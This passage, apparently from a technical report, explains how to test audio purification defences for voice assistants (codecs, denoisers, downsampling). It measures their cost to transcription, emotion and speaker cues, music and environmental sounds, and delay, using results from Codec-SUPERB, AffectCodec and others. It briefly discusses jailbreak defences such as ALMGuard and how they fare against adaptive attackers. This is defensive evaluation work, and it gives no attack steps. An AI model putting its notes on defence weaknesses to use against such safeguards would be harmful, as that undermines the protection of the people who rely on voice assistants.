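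The security results have held up less well. Hussain and colleagues found that, against attackers who knew about the defence, simple compression and filtering did worse than methods that rebuild speech from a compact description, such as a mel spectrogram. Jin and colleagues later found that defences borrowed from speech recognition were largely ineffective against attacks built for audio-language models.

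### Recordings that arrive already compressed

A caller's voice may pass through the codecs of a Bluetooth headset and a phone network before it reaches the operator's purifier. Ordinary phone lines and many older headsets carry nothing above 4 kHz.

Rounding errors accumulate across processing steps, but losses of bandwidth don't. Once a phone line has removed everything above 4 kHz, including any perturbation there, downsampling to 8 kHz has almost nothing left to remove. If two codecs add independent rounding errors of equal power, the total error has twice the power of either one, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 3 dB lower than with one codec.

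*Where Words Begin and End* (2026) suggests that bandwidth matters more than further compression. It tested programs that mark when each word starts and stops, first on speech reduced to 8 kHz and then on the same speech after one of five further codecs. The reduction alone raised the average error of Qwen3-ForcedAligner from 30.1 to 52.7 milliseconds. Adding a codec gave errors between 50.1 and 54.4 milliseconds for four of the codecs and 64.8 for MP3. These are timing errors, though, and a program can misplace a word's boundary and still get the word right. There seem to be no published word error rates for speech that has gone through two codecs in a row.

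Removing high frequencies can even improve the transcription of phone calls. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes calls that reach a voice agent at 16 kHz with only faint noise above the speech band. Filtering out everything above 3.8 kHz before a program isolated the caller's voice raised the number of words Parakeet got right from 120 to 170 with one version of the program and from 165 to 180 with another. The test covered only six noisy calls, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

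To measure how much purification worsens transcription for phone users, a tester can make four versions of each recording: the original, a phone version, a purified original and a purified phone version. To make the phone version, the tester keeps only frequencies from 300 Hz to 3.4 kHz, samples at 8 kHz, rounds each sample to one of 256 levels and converts the result back to 16 kHz. The purifier's effect on a caller is the difference in transcription accuracy between the phone version and the purified phone version. Comparing the purified phone version with the original would also count errors caused by the phone line.

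All four versions should also be equally loud, because in *ufakzeka-kulak*, making recordings 30 dB quieter raised the word error rate by 2 points on one of the three test sets, even with no codec.

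## Testing whether emotion and speaker cues survive

Suppose a user says "I'm fine" while crying. An audio-language model might respond to the crying, but not if the purifier removes every sign of it. If both words stay clear, the word error rate is zero, and no measure based on a transcript will show the loss.

Speech recognisers learn to ignore emotion and speaker cues because the target transcript in training is the same whether a shouting man or a whispering child speaks the sentence. The better a recogniser ignores these cues, the less its error rate changes when a purifier alters the voice.

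### How a voice carries emotion and identity

An adult's vocal folds vibrate roughly 100 to 200 times a second in ordinary speech, and this rate sets the pitch. The throat and mouth then amplify some frequencies and weaken others. The table lists the main cues in the resulting sound. Its last column is a prediction based on how each purifier works, and a tester would have to check it.

| Cue | What it can convey | Purifiers likely to damage it |
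|---|---|---|
| Pitch movement | excitement, fear, boredom, a question | low-bitrate neural codecs, resynthesis |
| Loudness | anger, energy, fatigue | any purifier that evens out the volume |
| Timing | urgency, hesitation, a person's habits | resynthesis, noise that fills pauses |
| Voice quality (breathy, creaky, tense) | sadness, stress, identity | added noise, denoisers, low-bitrate codecs |
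| Resonances | identity, age, and also the vowels | downsampling, smoothing, low-bitrate codecs |

Pitch survives a lot of damage because a vowel contains the pitch frequency and its multiples, called harmonics. A phone line removes everything below 300 Hz, usually including the pitch frequency, but listeners still hear the melody of the voice from the spacing of the remaining harmonics. Neural codecs are a greater risk because they rebuild the harmonics from learned codes. *AffectCodec* (Meng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that training rewards a codec for matching the whole spectrum, which it can do well while still altering the rise and fall of the pitch.

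Voice quality is more fragile. In a breathy voice, air hisses through the vocal folds, which lowers the ratio of harmonics to noise. For example, a clear voice might have a ratio of 20 dB and a breathy one 10 dB. White noise 13 dB below the harmonics, roughly the mildest that Djanibekov and colleagues tested, lowers these to about 12 dB and 8 dB, leaving a gap of only 4 dB. A denoiser could instead raise the ratio too much by removing the breath along with the noise, since both are hiss.

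The lowest two resonances mostly distinguish one vowel from another, so a purifier that destroyed them would also raise the word error rate. The higher ones depend more on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth. Downsampling to 8 kHz cuts off the top of that range, which has little effect on how well a recogniser identifies vowels but removes part of what makes a voice recognisable.

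### Measuring emotion

The usual test is to run a classifier, a model trained to sort recordings into a few emotions, on the original and purified versions of the same clips. Emotion recognition accuracy is the share of clips the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy can mislead when one emotion is much more common than the others. If 70% of clips are neutral, a classifier that labels every clip neutral scores 70%.

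Two other measures avoid this. Unweighted average recall takes the share of angry clips that the classifier labels angry, does the same for each other emotion, and averages the results. Macro-F1 also penalises false alarms. For each emotion it combines recall with precision, the share of clips labelled angry that really are angry:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and then averages over the emotions.

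Meng and colleagues express the damage as the emotion degradation rate:

emotion degradation rate = (F1 on the original − F1 after processing) ÷ F1 on the original

On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues by ten actors, they report that low-bitrate codecs cut macro-F1 from about 64% to 53%, a degradation rate of 11 ÷ 64, or 17%. This relative figure makes it easier to compare experiments that use different classifiers and numbers of emotions, but it doesn't account for chance. With four equally common emotions, random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so a 17% drop in the score is a larger percentage drop in performance above chance.

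### Measuring speaker identity

In speaker verification, a model compares two recordings and scores how likely they are to come from the same person. The assistant accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes it accept fewer strangers but reject the right person more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of these two mistakes are equal. A lower rate is better, and 50% is no better than random guessing.

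Here is an invented example with ten pairs of recordings from the same speaker and ten from different speakers.

| Pairs | Scores before purification | Scores after purification |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45 | 0.86, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.43, 0.34 |
| Different speakers | 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.40, 0.35, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.54, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.28, 0.21, 0.16, 0.11 |

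Before purification, a threshold of 0.56 wrongly rejects one same-speaker pair, which scored 0.45, and wrongly accepts one different-speaker pair, which scored 0.61. The equal error rate is 10%. After purification, a threshold of 0.50 wrongly rejects two same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts two different-speaker pairs, so the equal error rate is 20%.

If an operator switches on the purifier but leaves the threshold at 0.56, the assistant rejects three of the ten genuine speakers, or 30%, and still accepts one stranger. The equal error rate describes performance only after someone has reset the threshold, so a tester should also report false rejections and false acceptances at the threshold already in use. The same problem can arise if users recorded their voice profiles before the operator introduced the purifier.

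### What the first broad codec test found

Codec-SUPERB, the 2024 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, remains useful because it tested how well the same codecs preserve words, speaker identity and emotion. The researchers passed recordings through 19 versions of six neural codecs. Whisper transcribed LibriSpeech, the speaker verifier ECAPA-TDNN compared speakers, and a WavLM-based classifier sorted IEMOCAP clips into neutral, happy, sad and angry. The table shows some of the results.

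| Codec | Bitrate | WER | Equal error rate | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.96% | 0.86% | 69.84% |
| EnCodec | 1.5 kbps | 9.21% | 13.88% | 58.84% |
| EnCodec | 3 kbps | 4.34% | 6.85% | 63.54% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 3.49% | 4.28% | 66.18% |
| EnCodec | 24 kbps | 3.17% | 3.15% | 68.26% |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 6 kbps | 3.26% | 1.59% | 68.81% |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 24 kbps | 2.96% | 2.24% | 69.56% |

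The last row is the clearest evidence that word error rate cannot stand in for the other measures. DAC at 24 kbps did not change Whisper's word error rate, but the verifier made about 2.6 times as many mistakes. EnCodec at 6 kbps raised word errors by less than a fifth but raised the verifier's equal error rate fivefold.

A higher bitrate did not always preserve speaker cues better. DAC had a lower equal error rate at 6 kbps than at 24 kbps, and the seven lowest error rates in the benchmark all belong to codecs that work at 16 kHz. Converting recordings to another sampling rate and back may have caused some of the loss, or differences in the codecs' training data may have affected the results. Testing the conversion without the codec would distinguish between these explanations.

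Emotion accuracy held up better. The best codec, DAC at 24 kbps, lost 0.28 points, which is probably chance. With 5,000 clips, an unpaired comparison near 70% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and ten actors are too few to make that margin reliable. EnCodec at 1.5 kbps lost 11 points, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that emotion can survive even a very low bitrate. That seems too generous. If the four emotions were equally common, guessing would give 25%, so the classifier's accuracy was about 45 points above guessing on the original audio, and EnCodec removed about a quarter of that advantage.

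Four FunCodec models in the benchmark have the same emotion accuracies as four EnCodec models, to the second decimal and in the same order. EnCodec's figures rise steadily with bitrate, as expected, so the FunCodec figures are probably a copying error, and the table above omits them.

### Two codecs named AffectCodec

Two separate teams have since built codecs meant to preserve emotion, both named AffectCodec. Their tests of existing codecs are more useful to an operator than their own designs, because the tests include codecs already used as purifiers.

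Meng and colleagues compared codecs at 1.5, 3 and 6 kbps on three collections of emotional speech. Their own codec learned from an emotion model called emotion2vec, so to avoid favouring it they averaged results from three classifiers built on other models. *AffectCodec* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the EMO-SUPERB benchmark, which covers six collections, and included the older codecs MP3, AAC and Opus at 6 kbps.

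The next table compares both teams' results on CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak set sentences in six emotions. The last column applies the formula above to the macro-F1 scores that Shi and colleagues published. Meng and colleagues measured the word error rates with Whisper.

| Codec | Bitrate | WER | Degradation rate, three classifiers | Degradation rate, EMO-SUPERB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 1.5 kbps | 31.9% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
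| EnCodec | 3 kbps | 10.7% | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 3.5% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| DAC | 6 kbps | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| X-Codec | 1.5 kbps | 5.1% | 26.7% | not tested |
| Opus | 6 kbps | not tested | not tested | 27.1% |
| AAC | 6 kbps | not tested | not tested | 27.9% |
| MP3 | 6 kbps | not tested | not tested | 31.8% |

The two teams report similar results for EnCodec at 6 kbps, despite using different classifiers. Both also find that DAC does little harm at the same bitrate, so an operator who considered only emotion would choose DAC. That choice could change if DAC removes perturbations less effectively than EnCodec.

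A codec that preserves words can still lose emotion. X-Codec's designers wanted it to preserve words, and at 1.5 kbps its word error rate was 5.1%, against 31.9% for EnCodec, but it still lost more than a quarter of the emotion score. Opus at 6 kbps added only about one point to the word error rate in the earlier tests on read speech, but here it lowered the emotion score by 27%.

Shi and colleagues also measured how well each codec preserved emotion. They used emotion2vec to turn each recording into a list of numbers before and after coding, then scored how similar the two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Of the ten codecs in this test, EnCodec had the lowest word error rate, 4.02%, but the worst emotion similarity, 0.73, though the two measures came from different collections of recordings.

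SoundStream, MP3 and EnCodec at its lowest bitrate oddly have identical scores on two of the six collections, which may mean that the classifier gave nearly the same answers for all three or that somebody copied a number. The scores for Shi and colleagues' own codec are odder, because they beat the original recordings on five of the six collections, and a codec cannot add information about how someone felt. Shi and colleagues suggest that it removes distracting differences between recordings. It may also make emotions more typical, turning mild irritation into plain anger, which would be easier for a classifier trained on acted anger to label correctly. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. A tester can also measure the share of clips whose predicted emotion changed, which would rise if a codec exaggerated people's feelings.

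To preserve emotion, Meng and colleagues' codec reserves 3 of the 15 bits in each code for emotion features and uses the rest to describe the sound. The codec's structure prevents training from reassigning those 3 bits to sound quality. At 1.5 kbps, it lost 12.7% of the emotion score on CREMA-D, less than half of X-Codec's loss, but its word error rate was 12.6%, more than twice X-Codec's. At 3 kbps, X-Codec kept slightly more emotion on CREMA-D. In a separate IEMOCAP experiment, replacing the reserved structure with ordinary coding raised the loss from 5.3% to 14.4%. Neither team tested whether its codec destroys perturbations.

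### When words hide the loss

An emotion classifier can get many answers right from the words alone. "I can't believe you did that to me" suggests anger even in print. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, a 2025 replication study, trained models to recognise four emotions in podcast clips and scored them by unweighted average recall. Guessing would score 0.25. A language model that received only transcripts scored 0.564, while the best audio model scored 0.609 with the study's standard settings and 0.650 after further tuning. So a purifier could erase much of the emotion in the voice and still leave a classifier with a respectable score, as long as the words remained intelligible.

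This probably explains why Meng and colleagues' results differ so much between collections. At 1.5 kbps, EnCodec lost 21% of the emotion score on IEMOCAP, where the actors often improvised and their words could fit their feelings. It lost 40% on CREMA-D, where the sentences were fixed. X-Codec, which protects words, lost 9% on IEMOCAP and 27% on CREMA-D. The collections also differ in other ways, including the number of emotions. Still, testers who want to know what happened to the voice should choose recordings of the same sentence spoken with several emotions.

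Classifiers also capture some properties of a voice poorly. The replication study tested how well a simple formula could recover such properties from the models' internal values. For the best model, the correlation was 0.96 for average pitch but only 0.24 for pitch variation. A classifier that barely registers pitch variation will not detect when a purifier flattens it, though a person might.

A small listening test is therefore worthwhile, but it should ask listeners which emotion they hear before and after purification, because an angry sentence can sound rough and still be clearly angry. In *OpenACE* (Coldenhoff, Granqvist and Cernak, 2024), 36 people instead rated the sound quality of emotional speech after it passed through Opus and three other codecs at 16 kbps, including two that Bluetooth devices use. Average ratings out of 100 differed only slightly, at 60.5 for anger, 63.6 for neutral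 speech and 64.3 for sadness.

### Added noise and denoising

The replication study also tested its emotion models, which were trained only on clean speech, with background sound from city streets, stations and similar places at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. The best model's score fell from 0.609 to 0.546. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost about 18% of its advantage over guessing. Two other models, including a version of wav2vec2 that its developers call "robust", fell from about 0.56 to 0.43 and lost more than 40% of their advantage.

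That noise level is between Djanibekov and colleagues' middle and strongest purification settings if they used uniform noise, and slightly below the middle setting if they used Gaussian noise. But city noise is mostly low-pitched, so white noise would probably affect pitch less, and breathiness and the upper resonances more. The drop at the mildest purification setting, 13 dB, should be smaller than at 0 dB, but we can't tell from these results how much smaller. The study also lists five codecs, from MP3 to EnCodec, among its robustness tests but gives no scores for them.

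The damage also varies between people. The study found that, even without noise, its podcast models recognised the emotions of some speakers much better than others. It measured this inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same result, and the average for the podcast speakers was 0.33. A tester should therefore compute the drop for each speaker as well as the average, as with word errors.

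Denoisers need the same test, because word error rate is a poor guide to how well they preserve emotion and speaker cues. A mask denoiser keeps the strong harmonics, so pitch and rhythm should mostly survive. But it turns down weak time-frequency cells, which often contain breath, the fading ends of words and the trembling of a voice. Crying or fear may temporarily make speech weak and irregular, like that of the dysarthric speakers whose sentences suffered most from denoising, so the test should include recordings of people who are upset.

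As with transcription, retraining the classifier or the verifier on purified recordings would show how much of the loss is permanent.

### Testing the assistant itself

These experiments all use separate classifiers and verifiers. An audio-language model may react differently, since its encoder and training are different and most of its training concerned words. Meng and colleagues leave the effect on speech language models to future work, and the replication study excluded audio-language models because few were available when it began. An operator can run the missing test directly:

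1. Take recordings in which many actors speak the same sentences in several emotions, as in CREMA-D.
2. Ask the model to choose the emotion from a fixed list, changing the order of the options between clips.
3. Repeat the question with the purified recordings, and then with only the written sentence and no audio.
4. Compute the share of listening lost, with the written sentence as the baseline.

For example, suppose the model is right on 60% of the original recordings, 50% of the purified ones and 20% of the written sentences alone. The voice added 40 points, and the purifier removed 10 of them, or a quarter. If the model scores no better on the original recordings than on the written sentences, it was not using the voice. In that case the purifier does not harm today's users on this task, though it could after the next model update.

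Naming an emotion is different from responding to it, so the test should also include ordinary requests. The tester can play "I think I left the gas on" in a calm voice and a panicked voice and compare the answers. A model that tells only the panicked speaker to leave the house has used the tone. A text-only judge can score these replies if it is told how the speaker sounded. The tester should report how often the two replies still differ in the right way after purification.

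For speaker identity, the tester can play two clips and ask whether the same person is speaking. If the software reveals the probability the model gives to "yes", the tester can use it as the score for computing an equal error rate. Otherwise, the tester reports separately how often the model matches different speakers and how often it fails to match the same speaker. Some assistants may decline to compare voices, and those refusals again need to be counted separately.

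The margin of error should come from resampling actors, as with speakers in transcription tests. This is practical with CREMA-D, which has 91 actors, but IEMOCAP's ten are too few.

### What users would notice

An assistant that misses distress responds only to the literal words. A caller who says "I'm fine, just tell me the opening hours" in a shaking voice gets the opening hours. For a shop that is a small loss, but for a health line the distress could be the most important thing in the call. The operator of a health line needs the recall for fear and sadness, and the share of distressed callers whom the model mistakes for calm, because the average score across emotions is a poor guide to either. If recall for distressed callers fell from 70% to 58%, the model would miss 12 more out of every 100, even if its score on happy callers improved.

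Losing speaker identity causes more frequent and more obvious trouble. Suppose a household assistant uses the voice to decide whose calendar to read out, and a family member makes 20 requests a day. At the error rates in Codec-SUPERB, the assistant would fail to recognise that person about once every six days without a codec, about once every two days with DAC at 24 kbps, and nearly three times a day with EnCodec at 1.5 kbps. Real rates would differ, because picking from a few people is easier, but relatives often sound alike and speak from across the room.

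The assistant would wrongly accept strangers at the same rates. With EnCodec at 1.5 kbps, about one stranger in seven would pass as the account holder, compared with fewer than one in a hundred without it. If the assistant can make purchases after a voice check, a purifier that stops hidden commands could make ordinary impersonation much easier. The operator would have to count that risk in the security result.

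Someone who asks about a medical symptom may want the model to receive the words without revealing who spoke them. For this purpose a higher equal error rate is better, and the ideal is 50%, where the verifier can only guess. Even EnCodec at 1.5 kbps reached only 13.88%, which is high enough to annoy household members who are misidentified but too low to hide anyone's identity. A verifier trained on coded speech would probably identify people even more accurately, so an operator that promises anonymity should test against one. The purifier also has to run on the user's own device, since otherwise the operator receives the original voice. The operator can't use the same purified audio to greet people by name.

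## Testing music and environmental sound

Some requests depend on sounds other than speech. A user may ask what is beeping, which song is playing in a shop, or whether an engine sounds healthy. A purifier can preserve every word and the speaker's tone but still remove the sound the user is asking about.

### What a speech denoiser removes

Developers train a speech denoiser on pairs of recordings, one of clean speech and one of the same speech mixed with other sounds. The network learns to recover the clean recording from the mixed one, so training rewards it for deleting everything that isn't speech. The training data for MetricGAN+ included kitchen noise, so it learned to delete kitchen sounds. This training doesn't teach the network to treat a smoke alarm differently from an extractor fan.

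*Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as any sound that is irrelevant to what the user wants. Under this definition, a barking dog is noise when the user wants a transcript, but the speech is noise when the user asks about the dog. A purifier normally alters the recording before the model interprets the request, so it treats both requests the same way.

Their experiments also give some idea of what a speech denoiser removes. They subtracted the output of one denoiser, SE-Mamba, from the original recording to isolate what it had removed. They then mixed nine parts of this remainder with one part of the original and asked Audio Flamingo 3 to list the sounds, scoring its answers by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. With speech at ten times the power of the other sounds, the model scored higher on the mixture (33.7) than on the original recordings (27.4).

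The experiment did not test questions about sounds on the denoiser's speech output, which is what an assistant behind a denoiser would receive, so the size of the loss for such an assistant is unknown. The results do suggest that much of the beeping ends up in the audio the denoiser discards.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks "What is that beeping?" while a smoke alarm sounds in the hall. A common alarm pattern is three half-second beeps with half-second gaps, then a pause of a second and a half. The pitch is often around 3 kHz.

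A mask denoiser might give the cells around 3 kHz a value of 0.05 during each beep. That cuts the beep's amplitude to a twentieth, a drop of 26 dB. Most of the speech lies in other cells and passes through.

A spectral gate contains no model of speech, so a loud beep might seem safe. But suppose the gate sets each band's threshold at the band's average level plus 1.5 standard deviations. If a beep is *D* decibels above a steady background and sounds for a share *p* of the recording, the average is *pD* above the background and the standard deviation is *D*√(p(1 − p)). The beep passes only if

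p + 1.5 × √(p(1 − p)) < 1

which means that *p* must be below about 0.31. The alarm sounds for 1.5 seconds in every 4, so *p* is 0.375 and the gate turns it down. The single chirp of a low battery would pass. So would a knock at the door, but a running tap or an engine would not.

Resynthesis is the worst case, since none of its learned speech units is a beep.

After any of these purifiers, the model receives four clear words with little or no background sound. It can still make a fluent guess from the word "beeping" alone, such as that a microwave has finished. A more useful reply would be that it could not detect any beeping.

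### How noise, codecs and bandwidth limits affect other sounds

White noise hides some sounds much more than others. If a beep is 30 dB below the speech and the purifying noise is 13 dB below the speech, the noise is 17 dB stronger than the beep. But the beep's power is concentrated in a band perhaps 200 Hz wide, which contains only a fortieth of the noise power below 8 kHz. Within that band, the beep and the noise have almost equal power, so a model may still detect the beep. Rustling paper is easier to hide because its power is spread over many bands.

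Noise affects brief sounds even more. Speech encoders typically measure energy in slices of about 25 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond click is measured along with 25 milliseconds of noise, which lowers its signal-to-noise ratio by another 7 dB. A language model can often fill in a missing word from the rest of the sentence, but nothing else in a recording predicts a single click.

Music is hard for speech codecs because several sources sound at once. In its speech mode, Opus saves bits by predicting each stretch of sound from one pitch period earlier, which suits a single voice. A sung note at 262 Hz repeats every 3.8 milliseconds. In a chord of C, E and G, the notes repeat at different rates, so no short period fits them all. The prediction error grows, and at a fixed bitrate the codec stores it more coarsely.

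Neural codecs have a related weakness. According to *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026), developers train most of them mainly on clean or studio-quality speech, and a table of codes learned from speech may have no entry close to the sound of a distorted guitar. EnCodec and DAC should do better, since their developers also trained them on music and everyday sounds.

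A bandwidth limit that cuts everything above 4 kHz leaves almost every melody in place, because the highest note on a piano is 4,186 Hz. But it removes the upper harmonics that help distinguish a violin from a flute, along with most of the sound of a cymbal, much birdsong and a lot of the sound of breaking glass. A music test with only melody questions would miss most of this loss.

Ivry's compression test gives a rough estimate of the effect. EnCodec at 3 kbps barely reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on speech questions, so the overall loss implies that the model's error rate rose by about 3.8 points on the other 3,589 questions. That is a modest loss, but EnCodec's training data included music and everyday sounds.

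### Speech over the sound

People usually ask about a sound while it is going on, so their own voice covers part of it. Yin and colleagues measured this effect on SSEU-Bench, a benchmark that mixes speech with other sounds at controlled levels. The table gives mean average precision for three audio-language models. The last column shows their scores after software separated the speech from the other sounds and turned the speech down.

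| Model | No speech | Speech 10 dB quieter | Equal power | Speech 10 dB louder | Speech 10 dB louder, then separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 31.0 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 36.3 | 21.3 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 44.4 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 37.3 |

Fun-Audio-Chat lost 15 points even when the speech was much quieter than the sounds. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the three, lost 13 points when the speech was louder, which is more likely when someone holding a phone asks about an alarm down the hall. On a small set of 130 harder questions about sounds, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 43.1% with no speech to 34.6% with loud speech, or 11 fewer correct answers.

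The model already performs poorly on these recordings without any purification. Testing only isolated sounds would therefore measure the purifier's damage from a starting point that many users never have.

Other sounds also make a target sound harder for models to identify. In *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed a target sound from one of twenty categories with three stronger sounds. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy at picking the target's category from a fixed list fell from 66.9% to 9.6%, and the accuracy of two other models fell just as far.

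The problem is probably smaller for an assistant than that drop suggests. The prompt did not tell the model which of the four sounds was the target, so a model that correctly named a louder one got no credit. A user who asks about "that beeping" gives the model a clue about which sound they mean.

### A test in which denoisers hurt only speech

One recent experiment seems to contradict the argument so far. In *EchoDistill*, a study of training models to cope with noise, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three audio-language models on 3,600 MMAU questions, a third each on music, sound and speech. They added background noise at ten times the power of the recording, then tried several denoisers. The table shows how much three of these denoisers changed accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

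| Denoiser | Music | Sound | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet filter | +0.2 | −0.9 | −7.6 |
| Frequency-domain filter | +0.7 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Neural denoiser | −0.4 | +0.4 | −2.7 |

No model lost or gained more than 2.6 points in the music and sound columns, and with 1,200 questions per column, shifts that small could easily be chance. If denoisers mainly removed sounds other than speech, these columns should have shown the largest losses.

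The most likely explanation is that the noise had left little useful sound for a denoiser to remove. Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,200 of the questions with silence in place of the noisy recordings. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 55.0%, and the interval for the difference included zero. By the measure used earlier for the share of listening lost, the model was hardly using those recordings. The noisy speech recordings apparently still contained useful sound that a denoiser could remove, perhaps because some words were intelligible.

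The experiment doesn't show that denoisers are safe for music and sound. None of its recordings resemble the case that matters for most users, an alarm in an otherwise quiet house. But it does show that a denoiser doesn't always hurt performance on sound questions more than on speech questions.

The noise also makes some of the questions ambiguous. One example in the study's training data pairs the question "What is producing the sound in the audio?" with a recording of an airplane with faint water noise added. If the water noise had ten times the power of the airplane sound, a careful listener might well answer "water". A denoiser cannot determine which sound the question is about.

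### What the defence studies scored

Jin and colleagues measured how their defence, ALMGuard, affects ordinary use on 500 LibriSpeech clips and 800 questions from AIR-Bench Chat, all of them about speech. They used the same test for three simple purifiers. On Qwen2.5-Omni, added noise, smoothing and downsampling left the judge score between 7.23 and 7.28, against 7.26 with no defence. The test contained no music or environmental sound, so these scores don't show whether the purifiers degrade answers about either. The downsampling was also mild, from 16 to 14 kHz, which removes only frequencies above 7 kHz.

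The design of ALMGuard has the same gap as its test. It adds a fixed, computed pattern to the mel spectrogram of every recording, and it chooses the bins to alter by a score:

score of a bin = effect on stopping jailbreaks ÷ effect on speech recognition

The defence then alters the 48 highest-scoring bins out of 128. A bin scores higher if it matters little for recognising words, even if it matters for recognising a smoke alarm or a flute. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Jin and colleagues had to alter all 128 bins, and the judge score on speech questions fell from 7.26 to 6.02. They did not measure the effect on music or other sounds.

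Djanibekov and colleagues drew more broadly on AIR-Bench Chat, and they mention music questions as an example of what a defence should preserve. But they report only a single judge score per defence, even in the appendix, with no breakdown by type of audio.

In their figures, the denoiser added about a sixth as many word errors to clean speech as the mildest noise did, but lowered the judge score three fifths as much. This suggests that something other than lost words lowered the score, and missing music and sounds are an obvious possible cause.

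The hint is weak, though, because a judge score can evidently fall without many extra word errors even when the questions involve only speech. In Jin and colleagues' test, smoothing lowered Qwen2-Audio's judge score on such questions from 6.25 to 5.55, while adding only 1.9 points to the word error rate.

A breakdown by audio type would also have been inconclusive, because an even sample of about 200 chat questions would contain only about 40 on environmental sound and 40 on music. The margin of error on an unpaired difference would then be about 0.9 points for each group, which is more than the denoiser's whole loss.

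### Four sets of recordings

A tester can find these losses by running the purifier on four separate sets:

- **Speech only.** Ordinary spoken requests, scored on word errors and on answers.
- **Sound only.** Alarms, animals, machines and breaking glass without speech. The question arrives as text, so the purifier can't damage it.
- **Music only.** Songs and single instruments, also with text questions. Questions on melody, instruments and genre need separate scores, because bandwidth limits affect them differently.
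- **Speech over sound.** A spoken question about a sound that is playing at the same time, at several relative levels.

The fourth set is the closest to real use. *Solla* (2025), a paper on a speech model that also processes background sounds, includes a benchmark that pairs spoken questions with sounds. In the easier version the two do not overlap, and in the harder version they overlap at a low signal-to-noise ratio. The tester should give each answer two marks, one for understanding the question and one for naming the sound. If only the second mark falls after purification, improving speech quality will not fix the problem.

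The tester also needs to control for guessing. They can play "What is that beeping?" over a smoke alarm, a microwave and a reversing lorry, and then with no beeping at all. A model that gives the same answer all four times is guessing from the word "beeping". The answers should be free-form, because users do not supply a list of options. In Zhou and colleagues' test on clean recordings, Qwen2-Audio named 66.9% of sounds correctly with a list and 32.1% without one.

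Each test set needs its own score because most requests to an assistant are plain speech. In this invented example, the shares are guesses at an assistant's traffic, and the scores are judge scores from 1 to 10.

| Test set | Share of requests | Before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 95% | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Sound only | 2% | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Music only | 2% | 6.5 | 4.0 |
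| Speech over sound | 1% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The average falls by about a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from chance with a 200-question test, but the assistant has become nearly useless for questions about sounds. At a million requests a day, 50,000 would get much worse answers. Those requests may come disproportionately from people who rely on the assistant to identify sounds, such as users who are hard of hearing.

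With 400 questions in each set, the unpaired margin of error is about 0.3 points, easily small enough to detect drops like these. Alarms and other safety sounds deserve a separate count, since failing to recognise a smoke alarm is more serious than naming the wrong song.

A purifier can also add sounds. Yin and colleagues note that SAM-Audio, which generates its output, may produce sounds that were not in the recording, and spectral gating can leave faint random tones. To check for this, the tester purifies speech recorded in a quiet room, asks the model what is in the background of the original and purified versions, and counts the sounds in its answers that were not in the recording. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check on their method, which steers a model towards a chosen type of sound. They steered Qwen2-Audio towards the piano on 100 recordings that contained none, and none of its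 answers mentioned a piano.

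## Measuring the delay added to live conversation

A purifier that preserved every word, voice and alarm could still make an assistant tiresome to talk to, because the model has to wait for the purified sound. This delay affects every request, including those the purifier leaves undamaged.

### Where the delay comes from

A live purifier processes sound in short pieces called frames, and it cannot start on a frame until the whole frame has arrived. Many purifiers also wait for some of the sound that follows, called look-ahead, because a faint hiss, for example, is easier to identify as an "f" or as noise once the next vowel has arrived. The purifier then needs time to compute its output. Some defences also run the voice assistant's model more than once per request.

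In *One Model, Many Latencies*, Fu, Chao and colleagues (2026) distinguish algorithmic latency, which is the wait for the frame and the look-ahead, from computational latency, which is the computing time. A faster computer shortens only computational latency. Algorithmic latency would remain even on infinitely fast hardware, according to *Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement* (2025).

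Engineers describe computing speed by the real-time factor:

real-time factor = time to process a piece of sound ÷ length of that piece

At a real-time factor of 0.2, a purifier needs 4 milliseconds (ms) to process 20 ms of sound. Suppose it uses 20 ms frames and 40 ms of look-ahead. The delay is then

20 + 40 + (0.2 × 20) = 64 ms

This slightly overstates the delay if the model reads sound in longer chunks. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a module that decides when an assistant should speak and works in chunks of 240 ms. If a chunk ends where a purifier frame ends, the module would have waited for that frame anyway, so the purifier delays the chunk by only 44 ms.

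Other purifiers can't start until the utterance is complete. The sound arrives while the user is speaking, so waiting for it adds no delay, but all the computing comes afterwards. At a real-time factor of 0.1, purifying a five-second request adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 seconds, or 500 ms. That is about eight times the delay of the streaming purifier, even though this one computes twice as fast. A twenty-second request would add two seconds, while the streaming purifier would still add 64 ms.

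### Keeping up with the speaker

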